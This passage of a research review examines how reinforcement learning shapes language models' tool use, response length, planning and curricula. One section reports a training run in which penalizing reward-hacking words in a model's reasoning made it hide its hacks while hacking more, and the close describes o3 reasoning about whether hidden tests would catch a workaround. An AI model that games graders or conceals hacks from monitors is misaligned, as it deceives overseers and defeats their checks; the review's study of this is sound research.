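Tool calls would resemble fast reactions only if they became common before the model's judgment improved. The available training runs don't show this. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that a model learning the Countdown number puzzle went from fewer than one call per rollout to about one, while its accuracy improved over the same period. In the run by Hu, Lee and colleagues in which tool use increased, it rose gradually by seven percentage points while accuracy with tools rose by eight. Zeng and colleagues report an increase from 2.2 to 6.8 between the start and end of training, which doesn't establish whether calls increased before judgment improved.

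When tool use changed rapidly early in training, it fell. The model that had imitated examples with four or more calls stopped using tools in most of its responses within the first few of 32 training steps. The closest thing to a rapid early increase was the spread of Python code in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, but that model had no interpreter to call.

Tool calls can raise the reward even if the model gets no better at choosing an approach, because an interpreter corrects its arithmetic. On GSM8K problems that the commercial and very large models usually got wrong without tools, adding tools raised average accuracy from 16% to 46%, although selecting problems the models had failed exaggerates this gain. The benefit still depends on the model asking the tool for the right thing. An extra call often adds nothing once the model has the result it needs.

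An unnecessary tool call usually doesn't lower an outcome reward. It does only if the result misleads the model, or if the response runs out of tokens or turns. The call can still add considerable computation. Ye and colleagues point out that each result stays in the model's context, so the model has to process it again on every later turn.

Accuracy scores can hide poor judgment about tools. The three models that Hu, Lee and colleagues trained all scored between 66% and 68% with tools available, although one called them in 75% of its responses and another in 5%. Those scores alone don't show that the first model's calls made no difference to its accuracy, or that the second did better without tools.

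It is less clear that frequent calls delay other skills. In the same experiment, the model that called tools most often improved by 8.0 points when tested without them, while the other two improved by 8.4 and 5.4 points. Kim and colleagues also trained a model without access to the zoom tool. It finished at 58.1%, about one point below the model that used the tool early and then stopped using it. They suggest that early tool use helps a model explore, though the difference is small.

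Zeng and colleagues, however, found that without tools, ReTool-7B solved only one of 60 AIME problems in at least half of its attempts, compared with nine for the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Relying on an interpreter may have weakened ReTool-7B's ability to calculate unaided. But it was also trained to imitate examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, which could also have contributed. The corresponding 32B models solved almost equal numbers, ten and eleven.

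## What happens when length and tool calls carry a cost

Slowing a game agent's reactions shows how much of its success depended on speed. Charging a language model for tokens or tool calls makes a similar test possible. If the model's responses become much shorter and its accuracy holds, it didn't need the extra text to get its answers right. The simplest reward with a price is

R = correct − λ·n

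where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens or tool calls in the response, and λ is the price of each.

A model trained with a penalty on length and tool calls can adapt to it, for example by working more carefully on its first attempt, unlike the Quake agents, which had no chance to adapt to their handicaps. Its score therefore measures how much a model can learn to do without, which may be more than the original model could have lost without scoring worse.

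### Why one price doesn't suit every problem

Suppose a model can answer an easy problem immediately or recheck its answer, and can make a short or long attempt at a hard problem. The numbers in this example are invented, and λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward, λ = 0.01 | Expected reward, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, no check | 400 | 96% | 0.956 | 0.952 |
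| Easy problem, extra check | 1,000 | 97% | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Hard problem, short attempt | 4,000 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Hard problem, long attempt | 16,000 | 25% | 0.09 | −0.07 |

At the lower penalty, the longer response gets a higher reward on both problems, so the model keeps a check that helps once in a hundred times. At the higher penalty, the shorter response gets a higher reward on both, so the model gives up a long attempt that would have more than doubled its success rate. The penalty must be above 0.0167 to remove the check and below 0.0125 to keep the long attempt. A penalty between those values keeps the check and removes the long attempt, the reverse of what a designer would want.

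If every right answer had the same value, that result would be reasonable, because the check adds more accuracy per token. Using the same penalty for every problem fails when people care more about the hard problem, as they usually do with a model that already solves the easy ones.

GRPO adds a problem of its own. When all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, they differ in reward only through the price. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ:

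A_i = −(n_i − mean(n)) / std(n)

Four wrong responses of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the length penalty is. On a problem that the model always fails, training would only make it fail in fewer tokens. The same pressure is more useful when every response in the group is correct, because an outcome reward provides no signal there.

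### Shortening the reasoning

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, ran a test much like the one on the Quake agents, without retraining the model. They took responses from a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, cut the reasoning short, and had the model answer from what was left. In one version, they removed the last fifth of the reasoning. In another, a larger model marked the first passage that seemed to contain the right answer, and they removed everything after it.

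| Reasoning removed | Tokens used, relative to the original (%) | Average accuracy on five tests (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80.4 | 48.3 |
| The last fifth | 76 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
| Everything after the first apparent right answer | 76 | 80.6 | 50.8 |

Both cuts saved the same number of tokens, but only the blind one lowered accuracy. So about a quarter of the text could be removed without lowering accuracy, provided there was a way to identify which parts were unnecessary. The larger model may also have raised the score slightly by recognizing right answers that the smaller model might later have abandoned.

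A length reward has to get the model to make that distinction itself. Deng and colleagues tried one from Kimi K1.5, an earlier reasoning model. Each response in a group gets a length score

ℓ_i = 1 − (n_i − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses. A right answer earns 1 + ℓ_i, while a wrong one earns ℓ_i up to a maximum of 0.5. The reward never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, but it still favors quick failures when every response is wrong.

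Without further safeguards, this reward substantially lowered accuracy, and the model tended to stop reflecting. On one grade-school problem, the original model reflected eight times. After training with the length reward, the trained model reasoned for 103 tokens, didn't check anything and made a mistake.

Deng and colleagues made three changes. They gave wrong answers no length reward, trained on shortened versions of the model's own responses, and penalized the 20% of responses with the fewest words such as "wait" and "check". The last two changes together made responses 36% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The model kept reflecting on hard problems but reflected less on easy ones. The added safeguards produced this selectivity, not the plain length reward. The word penalty is crude because a model could avoid it by writing "but" more often.

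Wu and colleagues, who found that responses lengthen even on problems a model already solves, put the cost only on those problems. They sample 32 responses to each problem. If all 32 are right, they calculate a cutoff from the response lengths,

T = mean(n) + 3 × std(n)

and cut off any response that runs at least 32 tokens past it. They then score the shortened response again. If the cut removed the final answer, the response now counts as wrong and gets an advantage of about −5.6, while the other 31 get +0.2. The method leaves every other group alone, so it doesn't discourage long attempts at problems the model sometimes fails.

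The cuts affected only about 0.5% of responses, but the models' answers became far shorter. Wu and colleagues also limited responses to roughly 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training, but allowed all models up to 32,768 tokens in the tests.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before reinforcement learning | 30.0 | 15,498 | 84.0 | 5,483 |
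| 1.5B, DeepScaleR | 40.3 | 9,430 | 88.9 | 3,102 |
| 1.5B, truncation, 4,000 limit | 43.1 | 3,342 | 89.2 | 1,249 |
| 1.5B, truncation, 8,000 limit | 52.2 | 5,151 | 89.9 | 1,423 |
| 32B, before reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 10,299 | 94.3 | 3,557 |
| 32B, truncation, 4,000 limit | 65.3 | 2,622 | 94.5 | 861 |
| 32B, truncation, 8,000 limit | 73.2 | 4,151 | 95.0 | 1,369 |

Compared with DeepScaleR, which started from the same model and used reinforcement learning without truncation, the version with the strict limit used 65% fewer tokens on AIME and 60% fewer on MATH-500, and it was at least as accurate on both. This is a fairer comparison than the one behind the best-known figure from this work, a 78% cut in tokens on AIME 2024 along with a rise in accuracy from 30.0% to 43.1%. The baseline for that figure had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which would probably have raised its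 accuracy even without truncation.

The stricter limit was too tight for the 32B model, which lost seven points on AIME but none on MATH-500. With the looser limit, it kept its accuracy on both and used 60% fewer tokens on AIME. Unlike the truncation, the limit applies to every problem, so it acts like a large uniform length penalty. It also accounts for an unknown part of the savings, because these results can't separate its effect from that of the truncation.

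Wu and colleagues tested several models trained with a reward that directly included length. One of them, LC-R1, scored 6.6 points lower on AIME 2024 than the 7B model it started from, but only 2.1 points lower on MATH-500. The loss was again larger on the harder test, even though LC-R1 had shortened its responses less there.

### Charging for tool calls

Zeng and colleagues added a small penalty on tool calls to their reward. This cut calls by 66.7% in their 7B model and 60.7% in their 32B model, with accuracy almost unchanged.

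Zeng and colleagues reached a similar result without adding a penalty to the reward. They collected pairs of responses in which one reached the right answer with few tool calls and the other used too many, then trained a 32B model to prefer the first kind. It made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3%. Since two quite different methods removed most of the calls without lowering accuracy, those calls were evidently unnecessary.

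A penalty on tool calls works best if the model can recognize which problems it can solve without them, but models often don't act on that distinction. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the number of tool calls barely depended on how often a model could solve a problem unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved without tools, and often made none on problems it nearly always failed.

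Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, tried to make the price depend on difficulty. For each problem they sample 16 rollouts and block the tools in at least two of them, so that training includes some evidence of what the model can do alone. A rollout with c calls then has its original reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d)·exp(−β(c − c_min))

where d is the share of the 16 rollouts that are wrong, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct rollout, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a correct rollout that makes two calls more than the minimum keeps 43% of its reward if the model fails the problem 10% of the time. It keeps 94% if the model fails 90% of the time.

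Compared with ordinary GRPO, the average score over nine tests rose by 10.45% for Qwen2.5-3B, 7.27% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.69% for Llama3.1-8B. Tool calls fell by 18.33%, 18.33% and 24.59%, respectively. These are relative changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 54.2 to 58.2 and tool calls per problem fell from 1.81 to 1.48.

| Tests (7B model) | Score, GRPO | Calls, GRPO | Score, difficulty-aware price | Calls, difficulty-aware price |
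|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 1.08 | 92.0 | 1.01 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 0.93 | 30.0 | 1.00 |
| All five mathematics tests | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| All four knowledge tests | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

The model made fewer tool calls only on the knowledge tests, where it searches for facts. It still made about one call per math problem at both grade-school and competition level, even though the starting model had solved 90.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K without tools. The model apparently learned to search less, but not to skip tools for arithmetic it could do without them. The higher scores may also have another cause, because Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to words the model had been uncertain about in its correct responses.

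### When a model stops calling tools

Penalizing tool calls can also eliminate them almost entirely. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with OTC-PO, an existing method that compares the number of calls in a rollout with the fewest in any correct rollout from the same group. After step 300, the 27B model was making 0.01 calls per rollout. The 9B and 4B models didn't collapse in this way.

The standard for tool calls in OTC-PO changes as the model changes. If one rollout guesses the answer correctly without searching, the standard for its whole group becomes zero calls, and rollouts that searched lose reward. Such groups become more common as the model searches less. The decline in searching is then hard to reverse, because a model that almost never calls a tool has few chances to learn that a search would have helped.

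OTC-PO removed useful calls even before the collapse. Ye and colleagues tested an earlier checkpoint of the 27B model. On GAIA, the benchmark of long research tasks, it made about half as many calls as the untrained model and succeeded slightly more often, at 52.1% against 51.3%. On 2Wiki, whose questions mostly require combining two facts, calls fell from 6.8 to 2.1 and the success rate fell from about 80% to 66.8%. These shorter tasks had few redundant calls to remove, so training soon removed necessary ones too.

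Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, fixes a budget of calls for each task before training. The reward is

R = V × [1 + 0.5·tanh(γ(1 − u))]

Here V is 1 for a successful run and less than 1/3 for a failed one, and γ sets how steep the penalty is. The penalized quantity, u, is the number of calls divided by the task's budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the run never found. Repeated calls count twice. With γ = 1, one call beyond the budget lowers the factor in brackets by about 0.17 if the budget is three calls, but by 0.05 if it is ten.

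Multiplying keeps every successful run above every failed one, which subtracting a penalty doesn't guarantee. With the penalty of 0.02 in the invented example, a right answer after 60,000 tokens would score −0.2, below an immediate wrong answer. CARE-PO also removes the advantage of making no calls, because a run that finds no evidence has a cost of 1, the same as a run that uses the whole budget. Ye and colleagues add a stored successful run to each group, so there is always an example with tool calls for comparison.

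None of the three models collapsed with this reward. With a low-effort tag in the prompt, the 27B model succeeded on 57.4% of GAIA tasks, six points more than the untrained model, with 51% fewer calls. The 9B model made 59% fewer calls with almost the same success rate, 39.8% compared with 40.2%. When the prompt merely stated a budget, the untrained 9B model made slightly more calls and succeeded less often.

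The judge labeled 21% of the calls that disappeared from the 9B model's runs as necessary, 58% as near-repeats, and 20% as returning nothing new. More than half of the reduction came from runs that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those runs had failed. Calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the model always answered correctly both before and after training, so the penalty removed unnecessary calls from successful runs too.

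### Penalizing what a model writes

Token and call counts are hard to fake, but a penalty on the content of a model's reasoning can change what the model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

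If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The large drop in hacking-related words would then be mostly due to the model writing less about its hacks rather than hacking less. Google also examined a similar run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

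The result fits the argument for why training reinforces easy behaviors first, since a model can avoid the penalty on every problem with the single habit of leaving out a few kinds of words. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

A length penalty discourages admissions less directly, because it applies to all text. The evidence is mixed on whether it also makes reasoning less informative. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of shortening reasoning in three models and found that they don't always make it less informative. It cites one earlier study in which a length penalty made toy-task reasoning harder to monitor, and another that found no consistent effect. In the second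 study, the penalty counted words, and models learned to avoid it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have undercounted the text, allowing the model to lower its measured length without reasoning any less.

### Habits that a finished model can do without

When a model's actual token or call count falls sharply and its accuracy holds, the finished model didn't need most of the tokens or calls it dropped. The results for mathematics and tool use support this conclusion for a large share of long responses and extra calls. They also support the idea that these habits persist partly because an outcome reward doesn't penalize them.

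Average accuracy can stay the same even when some of the removed tokens or calls were useful. The 9B model stopped making some necessary calls but also avoided many loops that had ended in failure, and these effects may have offset each other. An easy test can miss a drop in performance entirely, as MATH-500 did for the 32B model with the strict limit.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether these habits were useful earlier in training, because Wu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues started from models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and Ye and colleagues started from finished Qwen3.5 models. A model might need long, repetitive attempts to discover a method that it can later carry out briefly. Kim and colleagues similarly suggested that early use of a zoom tool had helped their model explore.

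Wu and colleagues did see a possible sign of such a benefit. Once they began to truncate responses, the model's output quickly became less varied, and words such as "wait", which had opened alternative lines of reasoning, became almost fully predictable. They had to add a separate penalty on abrupt changes to keep the model exploring. Their 1.5B model also scored nine points higher on AIME 2024 with the looser limit than with the strict one. But the version with the looser limit still wrote longer responses at the end of training, which may have helped it during the test rather than helped it learn.

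Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing the same length penalty at different points in otherwise identical runs, then comparing the final models at equal response lengths. An early penalty should leave the model less accurate than a late one if long responses help it learn, and more accurate if they delay better judgment.

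## Whether better judgment develops later in training

The comparison with games also predicts that judgment improves once the easy gains run out. The fullest evidence for this order in language models comes from *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a model that first becomes reliable at the routine parts of a solution, such as calculation and formatting, then improves mainly by planning better.

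### Routine steps first, then planning

Wang and colleagues sorted the words of each response into planning and execution. They collected phrases of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They counted phrases in the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions as planning, because a planning phrase like "let's try a different approach" fits almost any problem, while an execution phrase like "so we add 5 to both sides" fits few. They counted all other words as execution.

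They then tracked both kinds of words while eight models trained. Their main measure for execution was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words it writes. A model that gives each of those words a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and at 90% the perplexity is about 1.1. In several models, the perplexity of execution words fell sharply early in training and then leveled off. The models also became less uncertain about which execution word to write next.

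For planning, they measured how evenly a model spread its use over different phrases:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of planning phrases that belong to type i. A model that uses four types equally often has twice the H of one that uses two. In the Qwen models, H rose steadily during training, along with accuracy and response length. The variety of execution steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were finding new ways to combine routine skills they had already mastered.

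Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the errors in failed responses. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors, such as miscalculations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all. They suggest that better calculation can't make up for a bad plan, but the result is hard to reconcile with a first phase in which the model mainly corrects errors in routine steps.

If planning is the bottleneck, giving it more weight in training should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called HICRA, which changes the advantage A of every token in a planning phrase to

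A + 0.2·|A|

In a correct response, planning phrases get 20% more credit than other text, and in a wrong one they get 20% less blame.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 45.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8 | 22.5 | 23.0 |

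(Average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent.)

HICRA beat GRPO by two to four points on the Qwen models and by half a point on Llama, where it did worse on two of the six tests. The recipe from *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which, unlike HICRA, gives planning phrases no extra weight, averaged 42.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, almost the same as HICRA. A model can evidently reach about the same score without the extra weight, but the recipe differs from GRPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra weight was useless.

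### What counts as planning

The measurements support a weaker conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues draw. Their execution category includes everything from carrying out a multiplication to opening a box around the answer. Models often learn the answer format within tens of steps, so some of the early fall in perplexity may come from formatting alone. A model can also have low perplexity, meaning it is confident, and still be wrong.

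If a model's arithmetic improved early in training, that would be poor evidence that training starts with surface behaviors. On the island problem, the model has to calculate 35 × 64 correctly to get the right answer, while boxing the answer only helps the extractor find it. A model that has become reliable at arithmetic can use that skill on new problems and under any extractor.

The planning category has the opposite problem, because it identifies planning by its wording. The published list of planning phrases includes "wait", "but", "so", "okay" and "let me verify", and other researchers count several of these as signs of self-checking. If a model's planning phrases are half "so" and half "therefore", and it starts to write "wait" as often as each of them, H rises by 58%, even if the model solves every problem exactly as before. Liu and colleagues found that, for nearly half of the questions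 on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected at least once, its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

Wang and colleagues removed a random 30% of the phrases and got curves of the same shape, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases. This test doesn't establish that the phrases measure planning.

HICRA also leaves open whether better judgment develops later in training, because it adds a bonus to planning phrases in both right and wrong responses. A phrase that is equally common in both gains nothing on average under GRPO. If half the responses are right, HICRA gives that phrase an advantage of +0.6 in the right ones and −0.4 in the wrong ones, so it becomes more common even if it doesn't help. HICRA's higher accuracy suggests that encouraging these phrases is useful for Qwen models, but the reason could be better planning, more checking, or exploration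 of more varied text.

The order also depends on the model. In four of the eight models, the first phase was short or absent, and the variety of planning phrases rose almost from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models already have the routine skills. If so, whether a model goes through both phases depends on what it still has to learn. The link between phrase variety and accuracy is only a correlation over time. Response length rose over the same period, and a single change in the model could have caused all three.

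*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes another two-phase process. The model first learns separate skills quickly while its responses get shorter, then slowly learns to connect those skills while its responses get longer. On this account, long responses would develop in the second phase and could not be an early, easy gain.

### Judging a plan by its content

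Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, avoided the problem of wording by checking which steps a response took. For each MATH-500 problem, GPT-4.1-mini summarized the reference solution as a list of essential steps, usually three or four, without working them out. A response had a valid plan if it included all of these steps. The researchers then measured how many of the responses with a valid plan carried it out without a mistake. On the island problem, a valid plan would be to count the arrangements, find the probability of one and multiply. A response that followed this plan but miscounted the arrangements as 30 would count as having a valid plan with an execution error.

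They applied this test to three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, before and after GRPO. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems before training. GRPO improved execution in all three and had a smaller effect on planning. The remaining execution errors could be shallow. On one problem, a 1.5B model's chance of getting the right answer depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", which made no difference to the mathematics.

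Training also didn't teach the 1.5B model to solve any test problem that it had always failed before. Qin and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem at several levels of randomness. The largest gains, about 35 percentage points, were on problems that the model had already solved in about 60% of attempts.

These results go against the idea that better planning drives most of the improvement, at least for small models on high-school problems. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for harder problems. A model that already plans well has little planning left to learn, and Wang and colleagues trained on harder problems. Qin and colleagues also compared models only before and after training, so planning might have started to improve if they had trained for longer.

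*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the strategies Qwen3-14B used before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each version of the model gave 16 responses to each of 240 questions. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same central idea, whatever their wording. The number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after.

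So a model can use a greater variety of planning phrases while using fewer actual strategies, although these two results come from different models. Using fewer strategies may be a sign of better judgment. On one programming question, the untrained model used three strategies in its 16 responses, including an efficient one based on binary search, which the trained model used every time. But Cheng and colleagues argue that concentrating on one strategy can suppress others that different kinds of task require, and their trained models did worse on some tasks outside mathematics than before training.

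Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 attempts. The untrained model may already have been able to use these strategies, because a strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 44% of cases. For such a strategy, training would only have made a rare choice more common, which still counts as better judgment if the strategy suits the problem.

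### From easy problems to hard ones

Models also improve in an order that has nothing to do with surface behaviors or planning, because they learn short problems before long ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out why for a simplified model. Each problem is a chain of L steps. The model can already carry out any single step and only has to learn which one comes next. If p is roughly the chance that it gets each step right, its chance of solving the whole problem is about p^L, and the strength of the training signal is proportional to

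p^L (1 − p)

At p = 0.8, the signal from a 5-step problem is about 7,500 times as strong as the signal from a 45-step problem. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the short ones. As it does, p rises for the long problems as well. At p = 0.98, the short problem's signal is only 2.2 times as strong. (In the full theory, longer problems also make each step less reliable, so the real gap is wider.)

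Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the model works through the problems from easy to hard although nobody arranged them in that order. Progress is smooth if the next problems are only a little longer, because the model starts to solve them while it is still learning from the shorter ones. If they are much longer, the model has to become almost perfect at the short problems first. By then the factor 1 − p has made the signal very weak, so progress stops for a long time and then resumes abruptly.

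They tested the prediction by training Qwen models to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training mixture had small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models learned the lengths one after another and made some progress even on the longest. With large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

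DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved in the same order at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* divides the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached at least 90% and stayed there. Over the run, accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from 55% to 90% on level 5.

In the multiplication runs, every problem calls for the same method, and the model only becomes reliable enough to apply it for longer. Someone who saw only the responses could easily mistake this progression for a move from simple habits to planning, because hard problems take more steps, and a model that has begun to solve them will write longer responses with more phrases for organizing the work. Huang and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet cover planning and search, so it can't show when a model learns to choose between methods.

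The curriculum also depends on having problems that the model can sometimes solve. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that when Mistral-7B trained on problems that were too hard for it, its responses became much longer with no gain in accuracy, and training broke down without better judgment developing.

### Progress after the training reward levels off

Once a model solves nearly all of its training problems, the reward stops rising. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that how soon this happens helps predict whether the model has learned anything general. They trained models on as few as eight mathematics problems and defined saturation as the step at which the average reward first reached 99% of its maximum.

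| Model | Step at which reward saturated | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) | Gain on hard science problems by then (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model reached its maximum reward fastest and improved least on other problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it largely memorized the answers. When they replaced many of the correct labels in a larger training set with wrong ones, its training reward rose almost as fast as before, which supports their conclusion. However, how quickly a model saturates is only loosely related to how much it improves on other problems, since Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much earlier than the mathematics model and gained slightly more on MATH-500. Some of the Qwen gains may also come from better formatting, because both Qwen models were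 base models and the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned.

Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama model's responses to the training problems were more varied than those of the Qwen models, though they had first suspected that it was exploring too little. But Llama's reasoning supported its answers less well. A language model judged whether each response contained the information needed to justify its conclusion, and many of Llama's correct answers failed this test. When the researchers counted only responses with sound reasoning, Llama's advantage in variety disappeared. The rising variety of planning phrases that Wang and colleagues measured could be misleading for the same reason, since they didn't check whether the reasoning around those phrases was sound.

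Most of the improvement in these runs came before saturation, and later training added at most 1.5 points on MATH-500. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found more improvement late in training with even less data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, repeated 128 times in every batch. Before training, the model was already very likely to get every step right except the last, a cube root.

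When a language model was trained on a single problem about a sail, its accuracy on that problem leveled off before step 100, but its average score on six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on a geometry problem instead raised the average score by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's responses to it mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, while its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

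The timing of the gain on MATH-500 shows how much came early.

| Step | Responses with a boxed answer (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

About 89% of the gain came in the first 60 steps, while the model was learning to box its answers. A second language model, told to accept a correct answer anywhere in the response, put the untrained model's accuracy at 35.8%, almost the same as the strict score, so the gain didn't come simply from moving correct answers into boxes. In one early response, the model repeated a single word and never reached an answer. Learning to finish a solution is more useful than learning where to write the result, but counting boxes doesn't distinguish the two. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 65.0%, so much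 of the early improvement didn't require a reward for correctness.

The last four points of improvement, from step 60 onward, can't come from more boxed answers, because those became slightly rarer. They may reflect better reasoning, but they don't come from the outcome reward alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues also gave the model a small reward for keeping its choice of words unpredictable, and without that term it improved little after step 150. Once nearly every rollout is correct, GRPO has almost no contrast between rollouts to learn from, and more varied responses restore some of it. Rahman and colleagues' stated objective has no such term, which may be one reason they saw less late progress.

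Words such as "recheck" and "rethink" became more common in the test responses late in the one-example runs, especially after step 1,250. When the same model trained on 1,209 problems, these words became slightly less common, but the model scored about as well. The late increase in self-checking therefore wasn't necessary for the higher score.

### Whether easy gains delay judgment or prepare for it

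Wang, Xu and colleagues believe that an early focus on routine steps can do lasting harm. Their Llama-3.1-8B base model became more confident in carrying out these steps, but its planning phrases didn't become more varied afterward. Its accuracy stalled and eventually fell. They suggest that training had fixed the model on simple ways of reasoning before it was able to explore better ones. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a similar effect in a small simulation, where training first strengthens a common but mediocre choice at the expense of a rare but better one. The mediocre choice can decline later in training.

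A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that the model lacked the necessary background. A Llama model of the same size that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses began to vary its planning phrases as soon as training started. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of background directly by fine-tuning a Llama base model on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions, and then running reinforcement learning on eight examples. Only the version trained on full reasoning improved substantially, and it improved most if it had also been trained on about 52 billion extra tokens of mathematical text. Both versions had been trained to give answers in the expected form before reinforcement learning, so making that easy gain early wasn't enough to produce better reasoning.

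Reliable calculation, on the other hand, probably prepares for better planning. An outcome reward can favor a good plan only if the model carries it out correctly. If a plan takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the plan succeeds 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, so the reward is a much clearer signal that the plan is good. Correct formatting helps in the same way in the toy model, where correct answers count only if the extractor can read them. The multiplication runs provide the best experimental support, since practice on short numbers made long ones learnable.

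The evidence mostly suggests that surface behaviors other than format neither help nor hinder the development of better judgment later in training. A needless self-check, for example, doesn't make the next calculation more reliable, and there is little sign that it stops the model from learning a better approach.

The source of the reward also affects how much a model can keep learning after the easy gains. A game agent that trains against copies of itself wins about half its games however good it becomes, so it can always learn from the difference between winning and losing play. A language model trains on a fixed set of problems and has little left to learn from once it reliably solves nearly all of them.

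A habit that every rollout shares gives none of them an advantage, just as fast reactions give no advantage against an equally fast opponent. But a better opponent also makes the game harder, which can force the agent to find a new plan. The Quake agents met such opponents and kept changing their style throughout training. Mathematics problems don't get harder unless researchers add harder ones. A broad range of difficulty can partly substitute for better opponents, as in the multiplication runs, but only until the model reaches the hardest problems.

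In self-play, an opponent may also learn to counter a trick, whereas a flaw in a fixed checker can be exploited for the whole run. But self-play doesn't guarantee that an opponent will find the counter. The Melee agent, for example, was helpless against a player who crouched.

### Growing attention to the grader

Some reasoning that develops later in training concerns the reward itself. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that made its o3 model more capable, before any safety training. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when that information isn't part of the task. For example, the model's reasoning on an impossible programming assignment covered whether hidden tests would catch its planned workaround.

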